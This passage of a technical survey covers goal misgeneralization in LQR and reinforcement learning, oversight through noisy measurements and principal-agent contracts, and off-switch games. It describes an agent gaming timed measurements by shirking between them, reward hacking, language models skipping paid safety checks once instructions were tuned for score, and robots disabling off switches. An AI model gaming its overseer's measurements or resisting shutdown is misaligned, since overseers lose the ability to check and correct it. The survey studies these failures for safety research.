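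In the ordinary multi-step LQR problem, the gap between training and test cost grew roughly with the square root of the number of distractor variables. The one-step formula shows no such growth. Song and colleagues narrowed the gap by replacing the gain matrix with a product of several matrices, or by making these matrices wider. Both changes lead gradient descent to a solution with smaller weights, but neither expands the set of possible controllers, because the product is still a single matrix. Generalization bounds from supervised learning did not predict the improvement.

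The same pattern appeared in some larger systems. In CoinRun, a game where the agent runs through a level to reach a coin, bigger fully connected networks generalized better when trained on unlimited levels. Greater size does not fully solve the problem, though. When Song and colleagues trained a range of image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels, all of them scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new levels.

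In another of their tests, three convolutional networks received only the distractor as input, so they could succeed only by memorizing each level. When the underlying task was an LQR problem, the smallest network could memorize 30 levels but not 50, the next could memorize 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorize even 2. The larger networks also had a different design, so their size may not explain why they memorized less.

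Other researchers have used LQR with distractors to test methods that look for a rule shared by all training environments. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, give each environment its own policy and control the system with the average of these policies. The policies take turns adjusting so that the average does better in their own environment. Training aims for a point at which no environment would gain from a further change. With 20 state variables and 1,000 distractor variables, the costs in a new environment were:

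| Method | 2 training environments | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Gradient descent with an extra linear layer | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Invariant policy optimization | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Controller that sees the true state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

The method helped, but its requirement that a controller be optimal in every environment cannot fully explain the improvement. Ten environments with 20 state variables place only 200 conditions on the 1,000 distractor weights for each action, so a controller can be optimal in all ten while relying entirely on distractors. The improvement must therefore come from how training reaches a solution. The advantage also depended on the number of distractor variables. With only 100 of them and five environments, the extra linear layer did better, at 36.3 against 42.5.

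Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, came close to the optimal cost with only two training environments. They treat observations from different environments as equivalent if the best actions are the same, immediately and in the states that follow. Merging equivalent observations trains the learner to ignore any differences between them. Unlike the other methods, this one requires first working out the best actions in the training environments. Invariant policy optimization, extra layers and a penalty that favours sparse weights all solved the training environments but did very badly in new ones.

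Comparing environments cannot help if the distractor behaves identically in all of them, as the flipped feature does during training. A sparsity penalty would make the failure in that example worse. With m = 2, it would put all the weight on the feature, because the feature needs only half as much weight to produce the same gain. After the flip, the gain would be −0.54.

### Starting states that training never covered

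Training can also leave a controller underdetermined because its episodes start from too few places. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study tasks of a fixed length H with as many independent inputs as state variables and no cost on effort. The best controller cancels the entire state in one step. The starting states used in training do not span the state space, so some directions are perpendicular to all of them. Any controller that cancels the training states has the lowest possible training cost, whatever it does in those other directions. (A cost on effort could remove this ambiguity, which is why they leave it out.)

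How well the trained controller handles unseen starting states depends on which states the system visits during training. Razin and colleagues prove that if the gains start at zero, the controller applies no control in any direction perpendicular to every state it visited. If A and B are both identity matrices, the state stays put unless the controller moves it. The states visited in training then stay within the span of the starting states, and the controller does nothing in directions perpendicular to that span. From a starting state of length 1 in one of those directions, the extra cost is the horizon H.

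The controller learns more when the system visits more states during training. Suppose two state variables swap values at every step, and training always starts from (1, 0). The uncontrolled system then also visits (0, 1). In a two-step task, the first gradient weights each visited state by the number of steps remaining, which is 2 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). With the learning rate that Razin and colleagues choose, the controller cancels (1, 0) completely and (0, 1) by half after a single update. The training cost is then at its minimum, so learning stops.

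The same calculation shows that the controller cancels 91% of (0, 1) in a 20-step task. For D variables that take turns in this way, the squared error in unseen directions is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² times its value without generalization. This fraction approaches zero as the task length H grows.

Razin and colleagues also prove that some generalization is typical when A is a random matrix, but the guarantee is extremely weak. It covers only one gradient update with a tiny learning rate, and for five state variables and five steps, the guaranteed improvement is at most one part in 65 billion. Their experiments with systems of that size showed substantial, though imperfect, generalization.

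In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and it does the same in the flipped-feature example. In Razin and colleagues' problem, the solution with the smallest sum does nothing in unseen directions, but gradient descent often finds a better one because the controller's own movements supply data about directions in which no episode started. These movements don't help with the flipped feature, because x and mx stay in the same proportion wherever the system goes.

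Razin and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that steer a simulated pendulum or a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) to a target. An untrained network applies almost no control, so both machines fall at first and visit states below their starting points. The trained networks generalized almost perfectly to lower starting positions, though for the quadcopter this depended on the distance from the training positions. Razin and colleagues also trained networks that did well from the training positions but steered towards a different target when started from unseen ones.

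### A wrong goal or only a wrong policy

It is debatable whether a controller with a flipped feature has the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible in new conditions. To demonstrate goal misgeneralization, the researchers trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles on the way.

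They consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than incompetence, since incompetence leads only to accidents, while an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The two failures also call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that giving an agent a better model of its environment should reduce capability failures, but could make matters worse if the agent plans with a biased model of the reward.

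Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new conditions. Either the agent is pursuing some reward from a given list, or it is following some fixed rule without regard to any reward. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the true reward is low and the first explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable than the second does. In a small grid world, they gave the two explanations equal prior odds. The probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent that went to the goal's old location and 7% for one that had memorized a route and got stuck.

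In LQR, one can instead check whether the learned gain is optimal for some other cost by solving the Riccati equation for the weights, as in Kalman's problem. With m = 0.5, the gain after the flip is optimal for a state weight of 0.27, about a quarter of the intended weight on the lean. With m = 1, it is optimal for a cost that penalizes only effort. Above m = 1, the gain is negative, and no nonnegative state weight makes it optimal.

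A sufficiently strange cost can still rationalize the gain of −0.32 that results when m = 2. That gain is exactly optimal for a task of any fixed length with a step cost of 0.026x² + u² and a final cost of −0.264x², which rewards ending far from zero. But this cost was chosen to fit the gain and adds no information beyond it. A simpler description is that the controller applies the correct gain of 0.54 to a faulty estimate of the state, −0.6x. It fails to bring either of its inputs to zero, so this is a capability failure rather than competent pursuit of the feature as a substitute goal.

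A small change to the example produces a real case of goal misgeneralization. Let a cart stay where it is unless pushed, so that x' = x + u, and let the cost be (x − c)² + u², where c is the position of a marker. The best gain is 0.62. One input is the cart's distance from the marker and the other is m times its distance from a lamp, which stands at the marker throughout training. Gradient descent splits the gain as before. If someone then moves the lamp to position l, the cart comes to rest at

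(c + m²l)/(1 + m²)

With m = 2, it stops 80% of the way from the marker to the lamp. The controller remains stable and is exactly optimal for a cost function whose target is that point. If the lamp is one unit from the marker, the designer's cost is 0.64 at every step from then on. The same ambiguity in training can therefore lead to a capability failure if the change in conditions reverses an input, or to a wrong goal if it moves a landmark.

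It may be unclear which wrong goal a neural network agent has. The CoinRun agent had one network that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The first network chose actions as if the goal was to move right, even though the second estimated the most reward at the wall.

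### Training on the cases that separate the goals

Training that includes some flipped episodes removes the ambiguity in the linear example, since only k₁ = K and k₂ = 0 is optimal for both signs. If flipped episodes are rare, however, ignoring them raises the average cost only slightly. With m = 1 and 1% of episodes flipped, a controller that splits its gain equally between the inputs has an average cost about 2.5% above the optimum. Gradient descent also learns the effective gain for flipped episodes slowly. Starting from zero, this gain follows the same path as the gain for normal episodes, but with small steps it takes 99 times as long.

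*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for a proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training guarantees only an average return within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. If their share in deployment is β, that policy's average return can fall more than βC below the best possible.

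Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy achieves there. An adversary selects the levels where regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the levels. They assume that the policy can observe which level it is in. Some policy therefore has zero regret in every level, so an approximate solution has a regret of at most ε in each.

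In the linear example with m = 1, the adversary would choose flipped episodes as soon as the controller did worse on them, so their rarity would no longer matter. With m = 2, their rarity would not matter in ordinary training either, because the split controller has an infinite cost on flipped episodes and even a tiny share of them makes its average cost infinite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about ordinary training doesn't apply in that case because it requires bounded returns.

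Their experiments used three grid worlds. In two, a mouse has to find cheese, which is usually in a corner in one task and on a dish in the other. In the third, it collects keys to open chests. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels led to the wrong goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In Langosco and colleagues' version of CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels had greatly improved generalization.

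All the regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal in the corner task when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. The best method could edit levels and was given the highest achievable return in each. It succeeded in every task at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. When it instead had to estimate the highest achievable return from the best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The agent rarely opened many chests by chance in that task, so the estimates of regret were misleading.

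The guarantee also requires that training can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. For the flipped feature, someone would have to think of reversing the sensor or build a simulator that could reverse it. The designer's cost function would also have to be correct in those unusual cases, where it is most likely to be wrong.

### Goals left over from earlier training

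Developers often train a system in several stages, each with its own objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the sequence of stages affects behaviour in new conditions. They trained networks to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, and then trained copies to reach a different object, which produced 108 agents. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

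The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of pairs left out of the fitting. This consistency is evidence that the networks had learned something closer to the cart's displaced target than to the flipped regulator's useless gain. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour. A preference from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

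To explain these patterns, Brown and Young model an agent's preferences with ten numbers, although the networks have 4.8 million parameters. Training on a goal moves these numbers in a direction set by the goal's features until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, so each stage projects the numbers onto a plane. The flipped-feature controller learns the same way. Its weights move in the direction (1, m) until the effective gain reaches K, and the scale m determines how fast the feature's influence grows, as prominence does in Brown and Young's model.

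The linear example also shows why earlier training matters. With m = 1, training on normal episodes gives weights of (K/2, K/2), and training only on flipped episodes gives (K/2, −K/2). Each controller fails on the other kind of episode. Training on normal episodes first and flipped ones second gives (K, 0), which is correct for both, because the second stage preserves what the first stage learned. If m is not 1, the second stage partly undoes the first.

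Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents trained in one stage, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the evidence that order matters much overall is weaker than the evidence that earlier goals persist. The experiments also used only one network design and one training run for each sequence of goals, and every object in the mazes was a simple combination of colour and shape.

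## Oversight when the overseer sees only noisy measurements

A controller that has learned the wrong goal can look correct throughout training, so a designer will want an overseer to keep watching it afterwards. The overseer has to act on noisy measurements alone and cannot rely on the controller to ask for help. More readings usually reduce the effect of noise, but they cannot reveal behaviour that never affects the measurements. They also may not help if the controller has interests of its own and adapts to whatever the overseer measures.

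### Behaviour that never reaches the sensor

Suppose the state follows x' = Ax + Bu and the overseer reads y = Cx. If two starting states differ by a vector d and the same actions follow, the readings differ by Cd at first, then by CAd, then by CA²d, and so on. The system is *observable* if these differences are all zero only when d is zero. With n state variables, checking the first n differences is enough, because higher powers of A are combinations of the lower ones. (The detectability condition on the cost was about what the controller has a reason to fix, whereas observability is about what the overseer can see.)

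Suppose an agent is supposed to balance two separate poles, but the overseer measures only the lean of the first. The readings have the same probability distribution whether the agent balances the second pole or lets it fall. Any test that raises an alarm 5% of the time when the agent balances both poles therefore also raises it 5% of the time when the agent neglects the second. Running the test longer or measuring the first pole's lean more accurately doesn't help.

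With enough readings, an overseer can detect neglect that has even a small effect on them, but not neglect that has none. If neglect shifted the average reading by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, about 660 independent readings would be enough to catch 90% of cases with a false alarm rate of 10%.

The agent may be able to erase such a trace, however. Suppose the second pole's lean x₂ disturbs the first pole, so that x₁' = 1.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ + u₁. The system is now observable from x₁ alone. But an agent that sees both poles can add −0.1x₂ to its push on the first to cancel the disturbance. If the overseer cannot see the pushes, the readings again carry no information about the second pole. The usual observability check assumes known inputs, so it is not enough when the overseer doesn't know what the controller is doing.

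### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have studied what happens when an overseer, whom they call the principal, rewards an agent for work that is only partly measurable. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the general model. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, gives a version with a simple solution and credits it to Feltham and Xie (1994).

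The agent chooses an effort for each task, written as a vector e, at a personal cost of |e|²/2. The principal values the work at v·e but can pay only on a measure equal to m·e plus noise of variance σ². The pay is a fixed wage plus a share b of the measure. The agent dislikes risk, so uncertain pay is worth its average minus ρ/2 times its variance, where ρ is the degree of risk aversion. The agent therefore maximizes

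wage + b(m·e) − |e|²/2 − ρb²σ²/2

and chooses e = bm. The wage only moves money between the two parties, so the best share is the one that maximizes their joint surplus, which is the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk:

b(v·m) − b²(|m|² + ρσ²)/2

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = v·m/(|m|² + ρσ²)

Suppose two tasks are equally valuable but the measure covers only one, so that v = (1, 1) and m = (1, 0), and let ρσ² = 1. The best share is then 1/2. The agent puts effort 1/2 into the measured task and none into the other, which gives a surplus of 1/4. If the principal could see effort directly, it could ask for effort 1 on each task, and the surplus would be 1.

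Budde splits the loss into two factors. One is the squared cosine of the angle between v and m, and the other is |m|²/(|m|² + ρσ²). Both equal 1/2 here. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, calls the corresponding properties distortion and risk. A perfect sensor would remove the risk and raise the surplus to 1/2, but no higher, because no share of this measure gives the agent a reason to work on the second task.

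A measure's correlation with the goal is a poor guide to how much rewarding that measure will distort behavior. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the example of a firm's earnings and its stock price, which may move together because the business cycle affects both. Even then, paying managers for earnings gives them no reason to make long-term investments that only the stock price reflects.

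In the example so far, pay for the measured task leaves the other one alone. Often the tasks compete for the agent's attention. Adding a term ke₁e₂ to the cost of effort changes the best share to

b = (1 − k)/(1 + ρσ²(1 − k²))

When k = 0.5, work on either task makes the other more tiring, and the best share falls from 0.50 to 0.29. When k = −0.5, the tasks support each other, and the best share rises to 0.86. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teaching, where pay based on test scores does more harm if work on basic skills takes time away from creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

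Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that offering no incentive can be best. Suppose a builder is content to work ten hours a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how the hours are divided between careful work and finishing punctually. The value to the homeowner is the number of hours spent on careful work, which nobody can measure, times the number spent on punctuality. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for five hours of each, for a value of 25. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to spend all ten hours on it, and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best linear contract in problems of this kind, even if the agent is risk-neutral.

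When tasks interact, a measure that resembles the goal is not always the best one to base pay on. In one of Budde's examples, the principal cares about a single task and can base the agent's pay on either a measure of that task alone or a noisier measure of two tasks that support each other. If the agent is risk-averse enough, the principal does better with the second measure, because the agent's effort affects it more strongly relative to the noise.

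### A hidden choice between two controllers

A linear share of the measure is convenient but not always optimal. Gibbons recounts a 1974 result by James Mirrlees that pay which jumps at a threshold can do much better when the agent acts only once. Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, use pay of that form for a linear system that evolves over time. (*Moral hazard* is the economists' term for the temptation to shirk when nobody can see effort, and LTI stands for linear time-invariant, meaning that A and B stay fixed.)

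The agent chooses once between two stabilizing feedback controllers. The high-effort controller costs the agent more, by an amount Δ, and the principal wants it because the principal bears the cost of the state. The principal sees only noisy readings and, after T steps, makes one of two payments depending on what they show. Let β be the chance of the higher payment after high effort, α the chance after low effort, and S the difference between the two payments in the agent's utility. High effort raises the agent's expected utility from pay by (β − α)S, so the agent will choose it only if

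S ≥ Δ/(β − α)

before discounting. With chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the spread must be at least 1.25 times the cost of the effort. With 0.6 and 0.4, it must be at least 5 times that cost. If the two controllers produce readings with the same distribution, β equals α and no payment works.

A wide spread between payments adds expense only if the agent dislikes risk or the principal can't impose fines. If fines are allowed, the best payments at chances of 0.6 and 0.4 are worth +3Δ and −2Δ to the agent. After high effort these average Δ, which is what the principal would have to provide if effort were visible. Jeong and colleagues' applications include both risk aversion and a rule against fines, since the agent's utility is the square root of the payment and the lower payment is zero. If Δ = 1, the expected payment is then about 1.4 at chances of 0.9 and 0.1, and 15 at 0.6 and 0.4, compared with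 1 if effort were visible.

The principal may therefore do better to tolerate low effort. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an action that costs the agent 0.8 raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.1 to 0.9. With no fines allowed, the principal has to pay 1 for a good outcome to motivate the action. The outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal, so the payment is worthwhile in a single step. If the chances were 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the payment would have to be 4, which is more than the outcome is worth.

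Jeong and colleagues use a *likelihood-ratio test*, in which the principal makes the higher payment if the readings are at least κ times as probable under high effort as under low effort. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same α has a higher β. Jeong and colleagues prove that the best contract with two payment levels takes this form. Because the noise is Gaussian, they can compute α and β exactly and then search for the best threshold and the best T. The system doesn't need to be observable, because the principal doesn't have to reconstruct the state as long as the two controllers give the readings different distributions.

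The earlier pole with a = 1.2 shows how this works. Let high effort be the optimal gain of 0.79 and low effort the gain of 0.37, which stabilizes the pole with the least effort. Gusts and reading errors both have variance 1. The readings average zero under either gain, so the test has to rely on how widely they vary. Their variance is 2.2 under high effort and 4.3 under low effort. Direct calculation, with the threshold that maximizes β − α, gives:

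| Readings | β | α | Required spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 6.3Δ |
| 10, taken 20 steps apart | 0.81 | 0.28 | 1.9Δ |

Waiting for more readings has a cost if the agent is impatient, because later payments must be larger. Both of Jeong and colleagues' applications balance this cost against the benefit of more readings.

In one example, the operator of a power grid pays a generator to use a more responsive frequency controller. The best contract uses 1.8 seconds of readings and pays $31.65, which implies that β − α is only about 0.02. The extra effort costs the generator so little that a payment of about one cent would be enough if the operator could see the controller's settings.

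In the other example, a health insurer wants a 30-year-old woman who weighs 65 kilograms to walk about 7,150 steps a day instead of 4,550, but sees only her weekly weight. The best contract lasts 80 weeks and pays $217.02 if her weight record passes the test. Here β − α is about 0.51. If the insurer could count her steps, about $56 paid at the same time would be enough. Jeong and colleagues do not work out whether either payment is worth making, which depends on how much the principal gains from high effort.

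The test is optimal only if the agent chooses between the two controllers it was designed to distinguish and then keeps its choice. Gibbons warns that threshold pay invites gaming when the agent can adjust over time, because a worker who has passed the threshold has no reason to continue. The frequency contract avoids this problem because the generator is assumed to keep its settings for 30 seconds, although the payment depends only on the first 1.8 seconds.

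An agent balancing the pole could do something similar if it knew when the ten readings would come. It could use the low gain almost all the time and cancel the whole lean on the step just before each reading. By direct calculation, it would pass the test 87% of the time, more often than the high-effort controller, with about half the extra effort. The average squared lean would be 2.9, compared with 1.2 under high effort. Taking the readings at unannounced times would prevent this.

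### Noise without a conflict of interest

Perrier's proposal to base alignment on control theory includes an example in which the overseer faces noise but no conflict of interest. The example treats neural network training as an LQG problem. The state w is the list of the network's n weights, which change with each training update and with random gradient noise. The overseer sees only a score, such as a measure of toxicity, equal to c·w plus random error. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and the controller uses that estimate to choose the next update.

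The filter and controller together minimize a single cost, which penalizes the score's distance from its target, the size of the weights and the size of the updates. The separation principle applies because this is an LQG problem. The model has no agent with its own preferences, so its errors are accidental, and it doesn't represent shirking or acting differently just before a measurement.

Even without a conflict, a single score leaves most of the network unobserved. In Perrier's equations A is the identity matrix, so every reading depends on the n weights only through c·w, and n − 1 directions are unobservable. Suppose the gradient noise adds an independent disturbance of variance 0.01 to one of these directions at each update. After 10,000 updates, the drift in that direction will have a standard deviation of 10. The controller doesn't correct the drift because the filter can't detect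 it. For the same reason, the steady-state filter equation has no solution when n is above 1 and the noise reaches every direction.

Perrier models conflicting objectives separately, as a game between two AI systems that each have their own cost function and influence each other's state. Perrier gives general equations for an equilibrium, in which neither system could do better by changing only its own strategy, and names interactions between AI agents and human overseers as a subject for future research.

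### What the agent wants

Perrier's controller has no interests of its own, but the agents in the models of Budde and of Jeong and colleagues care about pay, effort and risk, and not about the principal's goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for other motives. If the agent already has the same objective as the principal, the best share is zero, because pay would only add risk.

An agent with partly suitable motives can make up for a bad measure. Chaigneau (2026) shows that firms do best to hire managers whose preferences are biased towards whatever the firm measures poorly. The firm can then offer strong incentives for what it measures well without causing managers to neglect the rest. In the two-task example, an agent who cared about the unmeasured task as much as the principal does would put an effort of 1 into it unpaid. The surplus would rise from 1/4 to 3/4, even without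 counting the agent's own satisfaction.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* describes an agent's mixed motives with a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent gives each unmeasured quality 1 − λ times its true weight, and gives each measured quality a blend of its true weight and its weight in the evaluation. The paper proves that for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, an agent with a fixed budget of effort achieves less true value than it could. But the loss can be small. For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort it receives, and the evaluation covers one of them at its true weight. At λ = 0.5, the unmeasured quality gets 20% of the effort instead of half, but total value falls by only 5%. The paper suggests estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which works only if the agent does not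 behave well merely because it suspects a test.

Experiments suggest that no single assumption about motives fits all language models. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a model can check which of its partner's options is unsafe. If it checks, it is charged a fee k and gives up a reward of 0.35 that it could have earned by working on its own task. In one experiment with a scripted partner, checking guarantees a team success worth 1 in total, and the model receives a known share of that. A purely self-interested model should check only if its share exceeds 0.35 + k.

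Across nine values of the fee, GPT-5.6 Sol switched within 0.013 of the predicted share on average, and Nemotron-3 Ultra within 0.024. Fable 5 paid for the check in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff. It had correctly answered every question about which choice had the higher payoff, so bad arithmetic was not the cause. Claude Opus 4.8 fell in between, switching within 0.030 of the predicted share on average but still paying in 46.3% of the cases where paying lowered its payoff. In their visible reasoning, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

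This generosity depended on the setting. When Fable 5 played the full game without a scripted partner, it chose the check in 55.6% of cases when the fee was zero but in only 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, although the pair would have earned more if both had paid. An overseer could not safely infer from the scripted experiment that the model would pay for checks in other settings.

Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions for a higher game score. For Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of paid checks fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in these games always had the highest visible value, so the model could succeed by avoiding that option and skipping the check. An overseer who measured only success would have seen no problem. When Malenfant removed the link between value and danger, the team succeeded 12.5%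 of the time with the same instructions. When the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it never succeeded.

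## When a machine should ask or accept being switched off

So far, oversight has relied on the overseer to measure the agent or pay it. A machine can share this work by asking before it acts and by leaving its off switch alone. An overseer has to pay an agent to make an effort that it dislikes and nobody can see, but a machine that pursues people's goals and is unsure what they are has a reason to ask without being paid. In simple games, a formula gives the strength of that reason and shows when the reason disappears.

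### A shared goal that only one side knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. There is an optimal pair of strategies in which neither player uses any history beyond the current state and the robot's beliefs.

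An observer who infers a cost from an expert's behaviour must work with whatever the expert does, but in an assistance game the human has a reason to teach. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, and a robot that expected such behaviour would conclude that staples are much better and make 90 of them. By direct calculation, the total value is 46.9. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02 in value, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

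### The value of leaving the switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the assistance game to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it, here a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ².

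If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth μ times the chance of being allowed to act. That is never better than the best of acting and shutting down, so the robot would have no reason to wait. A rational human, however, allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Subtracting the value of the robot's best alternative gives the incentive to defer:

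μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) − max(μ, 0)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and φ is its density. The incentive is never negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any belief, Gaussian or not. It shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident, however. These values are for σ = 1:

| Mean μ | Incentive to defer | Highest human error rate at which the robot still defers |
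|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.4% |

The last column comes from a direct calculation that assumes the human makes the wrong choice equally often whatever the stakes. A robot that is fairly sure of its action will consult a person only if that person very rarely makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake and allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means a less reliable human. The incentive becomes

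σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decision tracks U. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. For a perfectly rational human, the expression reduces to the earlier formula. With μ = 1 and β = 1, waiting is worth 0.87 when σ is 1 and 1.21 when σ is 2, while acting at once is worth 1 in both cases. The robot therefore waits only in the second case, where it is less certain.

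A robot can be right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is certain of the human's utility U will defer only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the robot estimates the human's utilities from messages, reaches the same conclusion: if the human's rationality is limited, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

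Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the Gaussian belief and the particular model of error. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average value if it is good, and h its average harm if it is bad. Let m be the chance that the human mistakenly blocks a good action, and s the chance that the human stops a bad one. Acting at once is better than asking if

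p·m·g > (1 − p)·s·h

so the robot compares the good it expects the human to block with the harm it expects the human to prevent. (The condition printed in the paper has an error and could never hold. This version follows from the expected values in its proof.) Suppose p = 0.9, g = 1, m = 0.1 and s = 0.8. If a bad action does harm of 1, the comparison is 0.09 against 0.08 and the robot acts. If it does harm of 5, the comparison is 0.09 against 0.40 and the robot asks.

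### How often to ask

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but what people want can change while a machine is working. The following example is a direct calculation. A machine follows a target that moves at each step by a random amount with mean zero and variance W. The penalty at each step is the squared distance between the target and the machine's estimate of it. The machine can ask where the target is, which adds a penalty of c and resets the error to zero.

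If it asks every T steps, the expected squared errors in between are 0, W, 2W and so on up to (T − 1)W. The average cost per step is therefore

c/T + W(T − 1)/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best interval of about √(2c/W). A machine that is wrong about W will choose the wrong interval. With c = 8 and a true W of 1:

| W the machine believes | Steps between questions | Cost it expects | True cost |
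|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 | 19.7 |

The overconfident machine asks too rarely, and it expects to do better than a well-calibrated one but does worse. As the W it assumes approaches zero, it stops asking and the true cost grows without limit.

Overestimating W by a factor of four gives the same total loss, 4.5, as underestimating it by the same factor. The machine that overestimates W asks every 2 steps and loses 4.0 to questions and 0.5 to errors, while the one that underestimates it asks every 8 steps and loses 1.0 to questions and 3.5 to errors. A designer who is unsure of W and worries more about errors than about interruptions should therefore guess high.

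The answers also contain evidence about W. After 8 steps, the machine that assumes W is 0.25 predicts an average squared correction of 2, but the true average is 8. It could detect this mismatch and start asking more often. A standard Kalman filter would not, because it computes its uncertainty from the assumed variances regardless of how large its errors are. A more overconfident machine also gets this evidence more slowly, because the evidence comes only with the answers and the machine asks less often.

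In simulations of the one-step game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its stated uncertainty matched its actual uncertainty. Making it less certain than the evidence justified gave it a stronger incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When each side knows something the other does not

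In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that without this assumption, a robot may do best by not deferring to the human, even if the human is perfectly rational and has the same goal.

In their example, an AI assistant has a piece of code that will delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

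| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

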